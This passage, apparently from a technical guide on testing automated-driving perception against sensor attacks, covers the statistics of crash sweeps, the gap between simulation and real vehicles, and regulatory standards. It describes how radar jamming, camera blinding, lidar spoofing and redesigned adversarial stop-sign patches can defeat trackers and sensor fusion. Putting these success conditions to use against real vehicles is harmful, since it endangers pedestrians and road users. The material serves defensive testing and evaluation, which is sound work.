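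Interactions also take more runs to detect than simple effects. The difference between the two changes above is 34 points, and it depends on four rates, each with its own random error. With 10 runs for each rate, the standard deviation of the difference is about 21 points, so the tester could easily miss the interaction. With 30 runs for each rate, it falls to about 12 points.

When a failing setting combines several attacks or conditions, the tester can find which are necessary by removing them one at a time. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* automates this. Delta debugging cuts parts out of a failing test and keeps each shorter version that still fails, until removing any one remaining part would make the failure disappear. If glare and jamming both remain, the crash needed both. Because a test may fail only some of the time, the method compares repeated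 runs statistically instead of relying on one. In trials on lift-control software and a small mobile robot, the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. This helps in a sweep because a crash that recurs in most runs is far easier to trace.

### How much repeated runs can show

The published jamming table gives one verdict per cell. Near the boundary, one run may not be enough because repeated runs of the same setting can end differently. Osikowicz and colleagues found considerable variation in the CARLA simulator within the first ten seconds of a drive, about as long as a pedestrian test lasts.

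Suppose the true crash probability is 40% with the jammer at 40 metres and 10% at 50 metres. If each distance is run once, 6% of such pairs will show the reverse pattern, with a safe result at 40 metres and a crash at 50 (0.6 × 0.1). In a table with five rows, each containing one such pair, the chance of at least one reversal is 27%. A lone "Crash" on the safe side of the boundary is therefore a reason to repeat the run before trying to explain it. The Apollo crash at 90 metres is harder to attribute to chance, because it occurred for eight positions of the vehicle ahead and the researchers had set up the software to behave the same way every time.

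With repeated runs, each cell contains a crash rate instead of a verdict. A rate of zero is the easiest to misread. If a setting crashes with probability *p*, the chance of no crash in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high *p* makes such a clean record unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of a clean record has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

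| Runs without a crash | 95% upper bound on the crash probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A setting with no crashes in 10 runs could still crash about a quarter of the time, which is the upper bound at 95% confidence. For a larger number of runs *n*, this bound is close to 3/*n*. If all 10 runs crash, the same reasoning gives a lower bound of 74% on the crash probability. If one run in 10 crashes, the upper bound is 39%, the probability at which the chance of seeing no more than one crash is 5%.

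The 95% means that, on average, at least 95% of the bounds calculated this way will be correct. For the invented car's 266 settings, an average of up to 13 bounds could therefore be wrong. To be 95% confident that all 266 are correct at once, the tester can replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/266. The bound for a setting with no crashes then rises to 58% after 10 runs and 25% after 30.

All these figures assume independent runs. Ten runs with the same seed in a perfectly repeatable simulator give identical results, so they count as one run and the correct bound is 95%, not 26%. Runs can also influence one another, for instance if the simulator keeps something in memory or the computer slows down. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) distinguishes tests whose outcomes vary with a stable probability from tests whose outcomes depend on what happened before, and suggests the *turning point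 test* to tell them apart. The tester lists the scores in run order and counts the peaks and troughs. A random series of *n* scores has 2(*n* − 2)/3 of them on average, or about 19 for 30 runs. A count far from this suggests that neighbouring runs are related. The test needs a continuous score, such as the robustness value, because a series of crashes and safe runs has too many ties.

### The worst of many settings

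After a sweep, it is natural to look first at the settings with the most crashes. Some of them will be there by luck. Suppose that all 266 settings of the invented car have the same true crash probability of 10%, and each gets 10 runs. The chance that a given setting crashes at least four times is

1 − [0.9¹⁰ + 10(0.1)(0.9⁹) + 45(0.1²)(0.9⁸) + 120(0.1³)(0.9⁷)] = 1.3%

Across the 266 settings, the tester should expect about three (3.4 on average) to have a crash rate of 40% or more by chance, even though no setting is worse than any other. There is a 97% chance of at least one. About 93 settings will have no crashes. A tester who compared the two groups could easily invent a reason for the difference.

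This is *selection bias*. The settings were chosen for their high crash counts, so those counts are too high on average. The remedy is to run the worst settings again with fresh seeds and estimate their crash rates from the new runs alone. Including the old runs would bring back part of the bias. For example, if a setting crashes in four of the first 10 runs and three of the next 30, the combined rate is 17.5%, but the unbiased estimate from the new runs is 10%.

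Thirty new runs are usually enough to distinguish a dangerous setting from one that produced crashes by chance. If the tester requires at least eight crashes in 30 runs, a setting with a true crash probability of 10% has less than a 1% chance of meeting the threshold, while one with a probability of 40% has about a 96% chance. Testing three settings this way takes 90 runs, or three hours at two minutes per run.

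The safest settings need the same treatment. If a tester picks the sensor configuration with the fewest crashes out of many, its count is probably too low, and a manufacturer who relied on it would see more crashes than expected. The problem gets worse as the sweep grows, because with more configurations it is more likely that one has few crashes by chance.

### Failure rates over a grid

In the invented jamming table, 17 of the 30 cells are crashes, or 57%. This percentage depends on the listed values, so it is not the rate at which jamming makes the car crash. With strengths of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 dB and the same distances, it would be 23%.

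A probability of failure needs something that the grid doesn't contain, which is how often each setting occurs. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) gives the standard definition: the probability density of the inputs, integrated over all the inputs that cause a failure. For a finite list of settings, the integral becomes a sum,

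*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

where *p*ᵢ is the crash probability at setting *i* and *w*ᵢ is the share of cases in which that setting occurs. The failure rate over a grid is what this formula gives if every *w*ᵢ is 1/*n*. In other words, it assumes that a jammer at 40 dB and 10 metres is exactly as common as one at 0 dB and 60 metres. If 90% of jammers had the lowest strength in the invented table and the rest were spread evenly over the other four, the figure would be 7% instead of 57%.

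Some engineering studies assume that all values in a range are equally likely. *An efficient, accurate, and interpretable machine learning method* (2026) does so for an example with three uncertain inputs and obtains a failure probability of about 0.300. That result is valid under this assumption, but it depends on the chosen range. If the range were twice as wide and the added half contained no failures, the probability would be about 0.150.

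Even accurate weights for the settings might not stay accurate under attack, because the attacker chooses the setting. The crash probability at the worst setting the attacker can reach is then more informative than an average. If 10 runs at each of the 266 settings produced no crashes, the 2,660 runs together would put a 95% upper bound of 0.11% on the average crash probability, but the 10 runs at any one setting would only put a 95% upper bound of 26% on the crash probability at that setting.

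Grid rates are more useful for comparing two sensor configurations on the same list of settings, but which configuration scores higher can still depend on the settings in the list. Suppose that a list has three jammer settings that leave a 50% chance of detection in each period and one that leaves 90%. On average, a rule that requires detection in 2 of 2 periods then confirms the pedestrian 39% of the time, and a rule that requires 9 of 12 does so 30% of the time. With one setting at 50% and three at 90%, the figures are 67% and 75%. Publishing the result for each setting lets readers apply their own weights.

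## Judging what the results say about real vehicles

Suppose a sweep finds that a 20 dB jammer up to 40 metres away makes the simulated car hit the pedestrian. For this to hold on a road, the real radar has to lose detections as the simulated one did, and the lost detections have to delay the real car's braking. The car also has to run software close to the version tested. If the sweep finds no collision, concluding that the real car is safe also requires assuming that an attacker would do nothing worse than the listed settings. Each of these assumptions can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own evidence.

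Simulation can understate or overstate a real vehicle's failures. According to the survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a simulator that is less demanding than real conditions creates "false confidence" because it hides failures that the real system has. Failures found in simulation may recur only partly on a physical vehicle, and different simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance software.

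### From simulated to real sensors

The best way to measure this gap is to run the same test in simulation and on hardware. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) did this in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. Their small model car, which had a camera and a depth sensor, drove around indoor tracks with obstacles, and they built a matching simulation of the car and the rooms. They ran hundreds of tests in four ways.

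| Type of test | Car | Sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | simulated | simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | real | simulated |
| Mixed reality | real | real, with virtual objects added |
| Real world | real | real |

In the two middle rows, a motion-capture system measured the car's position 100 times a second and passed it to the simulator, so that the virtual objects stayed in the right place.

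Pure simulation showed less variation than the real tests. Using the real car made the movement more realistic but left the errors in the simulated sensor data. Mixed reality came closest to the real world and was the only substitute that reproduced the real failures. Differences in perception also changed the driving more than differences in the car's movement did. This is a reason to doubt simulated results about sensor attacks, which act on the part of the simulation that was least realistic. But the experiment included no attacks, and its model car had a depth sensor that reaches only 5 metres, so the results are weak evidence about a radar that has to detect a pedestrian at 50 metres.

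Mixed reality could also help test attacks. A tester could drive a real car on a closed track while the attack model alters its sensor data before it reaches the perception software. The mixing rules that Lambertenghi and colleagues used would need to change. For depth data, their program keeps the nearer of the real and virtual surfaces at each pixel. This can add a false object, which hides whatever is behind it, but cannot remove a real one. For camera images, the program lays virtual objects over the finished picture, so added glare would not affect the camera's exposure.

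Industry engineers seem to judge a simulator by what it is used to test. In *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, participants said that a simulation good enough for planning and control may be unsuitable for perception or sensor effects. Some named lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour as costly or difficult to reproduce. A finding that the planner reacts badly when the nearest vehicle vanishes from the object list will therefore probably transfer better to real vehicles than one that depends on how a simulated camera renders glare.

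*SoK*, the 2022 survey by Shen, Wang and colleagues, reports one comparison that did include an attack. The researchers placed a stop sign with an adversarial pattern beside a real road and a simulated road of similar shape, and compared the detector's results. The correlation between the real and simulated results averaged 0.75 over 20 real drives and never fell below 0.62. They concluded that the simulator was realistic enough for evaluating this type of attack.

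That conclusion is a little too strong, because correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, regardless of their levels. If the detection rates at four distances were 20, 40, 60 and 80% in simulation and 10, 20, 30 and 40% on the road, the correlation would be a perfect 1, though the simulated detector would detect the sign twice as often. Detection also depends strongly on distance, which would produce some correlation even in a crude simulator. Testers who make this comparison should publish both rates at each distance. Even a good match for a printed sign would not show whether the simulator reproduces the effects of radar jamming accurately.

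A simulator can leave out processing that affects whether glare blinds a camera. Many car cameras use *high-dynamic-range imaging*, which captures a scene in more than one way, for example with a long and a short exposure, and merges the results. In the earlier invented example, a pedestrian had a brightness of 60 and the background 100. Added light of 200 pushed both past the maximum of 255, so she disappeared. A second image at a quarter of the exposure would record the pedestrian as 65 and the background as 75, so she would still be faintly visible. This protection is limited, because added light of 960 would saturate the second image too.

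Kühr and colleagues demonstrated this kind of protection on hardware. For *SoK*, their 2024 survey of camera security, they built an open-source testbed with an embedded camera and adjustable settings at every stage from the lens to the perception software. They note that earlier studies often relied on simulation or on unrealistic hardware such as smartphones. On the testbed, high-dynamic-range imaging mitigated a blinding attack. They tried one attack and one defence, so the result shows that the camera's processing can change the outcome, but not how well the cameras in production cars would cope. A sweep that simulates a single exposure may report crashes that a car with high-dynamic-range imaging would avoid.

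Whether simulated lidar results apply to real vehicles depends on the sensor's generation. An attack must produce echoes with the right delay to create a false object at a chosen place. Some newer lidars randomise the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern, called a fingerprint, originally to avoid interference from other lidars. If a lidar shifts each pulse by up to 100 nanoseconds, an echo timed for the old schedule can appear up to 15 metres out of place. Points meant to form a pedestrian then scatter along the line of sight. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes an attack that uses false points to mislead a vehicle about its own position, and acknowledges that the attack may have limited effect on lidars with these features.

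Removing an object takes less precision, because the attack only has to drown out the real echoes. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) cites earlier research in which no built-in protection was enough to prevent serious consequences, such as failing to detect pedestrians. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, reports that the newer sensors have different weaknesses from the first generation.

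A sweep that simulates an older lidar could therefore overstate the danger of false objects for a newer car but be roughly right about the danger of missed real ones. The tester can address this by adding pulse timing to the sensor configuration, with values such as "fixed", "random" and "fingerprinted". The attack model must take that value into account, or all three will score the same.

Hardware tests also have gaps. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) note in *Overview of Sensing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Technologies* that tests on a separate sensor usually keep both the sensor and the attacker still, so they don't capture the difficulty of aiming at a moving car. Tests on whole vehicles often examine only the sensing, because letting the car react would be dangerous. In one experiment they describe, researchers disturbed a radar on a real car and then fed the altered detections to the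 Apollo driving software. This combines a real sensor response with a simulated reaction, and may be the most realistic safe test for many attacks.

Tests on hardware can also reveal delays that a simulator in synchronous mode hides. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) measures how an attack on a physical platform changes its computing load, responsiveness, and steering and speed commands.

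### From a missed object to a crash

Most research on attacks against camera software counts the frames in which the detector fails. Shen and colleagues built a platform called PASS to find out what happens after those failures, by running an attack through a complete chain of detection, tracking, planning and control in a closed loop. They tested three published attacks that change a stop sign's appearance to hide it from the detector. The tests covered 45 scenarios, combining five speeds from 10 to 30 mph (16 to 48 km/h), three kinds of light and three kinds of weather.

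All three attacks fooled the detector. One of them, ShapeShifter, hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres. At 10 mph, each of the other two hid it for 50 frames in a row. But only ShapeShifter made the car cross the stop line, and only at 10 mph.

The tracker explains most of this. The detector recognised the sign from farther away, the tracker added it to its list, and the car kept preparing to stop after the sign had vanished from the images. A tracker deletes an object only after it has gone undetected for some time. Suppose the limit is 15 missed frames in a row, and the attack has only the stretch between 25 and 15 metres from the sign to reach that limit. At 30 mph and 20 frames a second, the car records 15 frames over that stretch, so the attack must hide the sign in all 15. If each frame is independent, it succeeds with probability *q*¹⁵, where *q* is its success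 rate per frame.

| Frames in which the attack hides the sign | Chance of 15 in a row |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 21% |
| 98% | 74% |

An attack that works in 70% of frames would almost never get past this tracker, and raising the rate from 90% to 98% more than triples the chance that an attack gets past it.

Several of the same researchers continued this work in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023). They printed altered stop signs and filmed them from a lane beside the sign, at distances from 45 down to 4 metres. They ran four detectors on the videos and measured the detection rate in each of nine distance ranges. Then, as a simulated car approached a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph (40, 48 or 56 km/h), they deleted the sign from the detector's output to match the measured rates. They tested five combinations of attack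 and detector, with 10 runs at each speed. The attacks hid the sign 5.2% to 71.2% of the time, averaged over the distance ranges, but the car never crossed the stop line.

Like crash counts, the figure of 71.2% means little without a control. The same calculation would count the unaltered sign as "hidden" 66.4% of the time. Both figures are for an older detector, YOLO v2, which could not detect even the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. The average gives equal weight to nine ranges, and the five beyond that distance count as successes for the attack whatever the sign looks like. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector recognised the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

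Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to take the whole car into account. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at rate *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*. At 6 m/s², that is about 10 metres at 25 mph, 15 at 30 mph and 20 at 35 mph. Hiding the sign once the car is closer than this achieves nothing, because the car will either have started to brake already or be unable to stop in time. They therefore concentrated on the distances just before that point. For the detector YOLO v5, the success rates changed as follows.

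| Distance to the sign | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10–15 m | 0% | 4.3% |
| 15–20 m | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 20–25 m | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 25–30 m | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 30–35 m | 96.1% | 100% |

With the redesigned attack, the car crossed the line in every run at 35 mph and in none at 25 mph. At 35 mph it had to start braking about 20 metres away, and the sign was almost always hidden up to that point. At 25 mph it could wait until 10 metres, and it detected the sign in nearly every frame just before that. Another version of the attack hid the sign 42% of the time between 10 and 15 metres and caused a violation in 10% of runs at 25 mph. On average across the attacks and speeds compared, the redesign raised the violation rate by about 70%.

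Speed had the opposite effect on the PASS platform, where the only successful attack, ShapeShifter, needed a slow car. It worked at close range, and at 10 mph the car spent enough frames within that range for the tracker to drop the sign. A tester who has measured an attack at one speed therefore can't assume that a higher speed makes it more or less dangerous.

The zeros in the original test may slightly understate the risk, because the simulator deleted detections at random, each independently of the others. On a real approach, neighbouring frames show the same sign from almost the same angle, so misses probably come in runs. In the 15-frame example with a 90% success rate, suppose the attack hides the sign for either all or none of each block of five frames. The chance of 15 misses in a row then rises from 21% to 73%, though the average success rate is the same.

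A tracker's memory can also make an attack worse. If a false object gets onto the list, the same 15-frame limit keeps it there for 0.75 seconds after the attack stops. At 25 km/h the car travels 5 metres in that time, possibly while braking.

Sensor fusion can also help or hinder an attack, depending on the rule for combining detections. Suppose jamming lowers the radar's chance of detecting a pedestrian to 10% per period, while the camera's stays at 95%. The car detects her in 95.5% of periods if one sensor is enough, but in only 9.5% if both must agree. Under the stricter rule, jamming the radar hides her about as well as if the car had no camera. That rule is better at rejecting false objects, unless an attacker can deceive both sensors in the same way.

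Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated such an attack in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, using recorded drives from the KITTI dataset. They inserted a picture of a car or pedestrian into the camera image and a matching cluster of points into the lidar data, 20 to 40 metres ahead. The perception software, which merges the two kinds of data before it looks for objects, accepted the false object in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5%). This shows that agreement between sensors doesn't prove that an object exists. The rate alone doesn't show how much the picture contributed. Measuring that would require testing the same scenes with only the lidar points altered.

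The pedestrian result is also fragile. The software accepted 166 of 200 false pedestrians at a confidence threshold of 0.5, but the median score of those accepted was only 0.56. Raising the threshold to 0.56 would have cut the success rate from 83% to roughly 42%, though it might also have made the software miss some real pedestrians. The scenes had no tracker and no moving car, so a false object that appeared once counted as much as one that would have lasted long enough to cause braking. Khan and Hasan also assumed that an attacker could produce the altered data, and left the physical test for later.

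Tests on a full-size car are rarer. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) tested patches designed to deceive traffic-light detection on an automated Audi Q5 in a closed test area in Karlsruhe. The car combined its detections with earlier frames and map data. Two of the patch design goals it tried, placing the detection correctly and suppressing green pixels, led to no successful attacks. A simulation without the map and earlier frames would have been easier to fool.

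### From the tested network to the one on the road

Researchers usually test public neural networks because carmakers do not publish theirs. *CATI* is an open-source framework for evaluating attacks on car cameras. Its developers trained two versions of the common detector YOLO for driving, one to detect objects on the road and one to recognise traffic signs. Several attacks that fooled commonly available versions of YOLO failed against these two. The developers conclude that attacks cannot be evaluated realistically on generic models.

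The result is a good reason to distrust a high success rate against a generic detector, but it is weaker evidence that real cars are safe. The two networks are not a carmaker's software either, and an attack that fails against them may have been designed for another network. Wang and colleagues tested one attack, using altered stop signs supplied by its developers, on a different trained copy of the same type of detector, Faster R-CNN. The attack hid the sign in about 47% of frames between 40 and 45 metres and in none at any shorter distance. If a different copy of the same detector is enough to defeat an attack, that failure is little evidence of how well an attack designed for that copy would work.

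Testing in simulation can also mean changing the network under test. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that public versions of YOLO v3 and v5 did poorly on images from the CARLA simulator. Both were then trained on CARLA images before being attacked, and their average precision without an attack exceeded 99% in two of the simulator's towns. Retraining was sensible, because attacking a detector that already misses half the cars would reveal little. But the retrained networks had learned what CARLA's cars look like, and no carmaker would install them. A tester who retrains a network should say so and report how the new version does on real images.

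Even a carmaker that tests its own network may test a different version from the one that runs in its cars. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* described shrinking a network to run on the car's computer, for instance by storing its numbers with fewer digits (quantisation) or removing some of its connections (pruning), and then repeating the simulation tests. Attacks need repeating too, because a detector that scores a partly hidden pedestrian just above its threshold before quantisation could score the same pedestrian just below it afterwards.

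How well simulated results apply to real vehicles depends on the attack. An adversarial patch exploits what one network has learned, so its effect can disappear when the network changes. Jamming that removes the radar's echoes, or glare that saturates every pixel, destroys the information before any network receives it. Results for these attacks should transfer better between networks, but they depend more on whether the sensor model is accurate.

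### From listed attacks to an attacker who adapts

The stop-sign experiments also show that finding no violations on a fixed list of tests does not rule them out for other attacks. They ran five combinations of attack and detector 10 times at each of three speeds, and none of the 150 runs produced a violation. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the average violation rate is 2%, but that bound covers only the combinations tested. The redesigned attack, used against one of the same detectors with the same kind of sign, caused violations in every run at 35 mph.

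More runs would not have helped, because a statistical bound covers only the set of cases the tester sampled from, and an attacker who has seen the results will choose a case outside that set. The same applies to defences. According to *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), adapted versions of a jamming attack still work against lidars that use timing fingerprints. The paper presents a new lidar chip and assumes a stronger attacker, who may know how the defence works but cannot predict the random values the sensor picks for each pulse.

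A sweep can make the same assumption by letting the attack model read every field of the sensor configuration, including the tracking rule and the type of pulse timing, but not the seed of the sensor's random generator. If the car passes only when the attack model cannot read the configuration, the car's defence depends on keeping that configuration secret.

A tester can sometimes cover attacks that nobody has invented yet by listing the effects an attack could have, rather than the attacks themselves. Suppose jamming can only remove radar detections. Over 12 sensing periods there are 2¹² = 4,096 patterns of detected and missed, and a program can run them all through the tracker in seconds. The result holds for every jammer, known or unknown, that only removes detections. If an attack can also add detections at any position and speed, there are far too many patterns to run.

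A fixed list is still worth running. One crash that recurs with the same seed is enough to show that something is wrong in the tested system or the simulation, whatever else an attacker might try. The list also works well as a *regression test*, which developers repeat after every software update to see whether the new version does worse. They can make that comparison without assuming anything about attackers. The list becomes less useful if developers tune the software to it, so it makes sense to keep some settings secret from them and to add new attacks as researchers publish them.

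### What standards and regulators ask for

No major standard sets a jamming strength that a car has to withstand. The security standard ISO/SAE 21434 leaves the choice of tests open. ISO 21448, the standard on performance limits, replaced the preliminary ISO/PAS 21448 in 2022 and still excludes deliberate attacks. Many of the same runs could be used for both standards, because a simulated camera responds to bright light in the same way whether it comes from the sun or an attacker's lamp. The two kinds of test differ in how the tester chooses the position, strength and timing.

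UN Regulation 155, in force since January 2021, requires manufacturers to have a certified cybersecurity management system before they can sell a new type of vehicle in the countries that apply it. They must also assess the risks to that vehicle type and test whether its protective measures work. The threats listed in the regulation mostly concern servers, networks and software updates. A sweep could support the risk assessment for sensors, but passing one doesn't by itself satisfy the regulation.

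The UN rules on virtual testing are more specific about simulators. Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises, and one of its annexes sets out how a manufacturer should show that its simulations are credible. The UN's guidelines for validating automated driving take a similar approach and list five properties to assess: capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. The manufacturer has to state the simulation's limits and compare its results with physical tests.

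Fitness for purpose is the hardest of these to establish for an attack sweep. A comparison that shows realistic braking on a dry road doesn't show that the simulated radar responds realistically to jamming, so the attack needs its own comparison. The UN changes its regulations through numbered series of amendments, so a test report should name the series it follows.

### An overclaimed result

According to the summary of the 2023 stop-sign study, "all the representative prior works cannot achieve any system-level effects". The body of the paper limits this claim to common speeds on roads with stop signs, but someone who read only the summary would think the attacks never work. The PASS experiments had already found violations at 10 mph, with an attack that the later study did not include.

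A defensible version of the claim would read, "Five combinations of published attack and detector caused no stop-line violations in 150 simulated runs at 25 to 35 mph. The simulator used one sunny scene and deleted detections at random, at rates we measured from phone videos. Each combination had 10 runs at each speed, which is too few to rule out a violation rate of up to 26% for any one combination and speed. We did not test attacks designed for the whole driving system."
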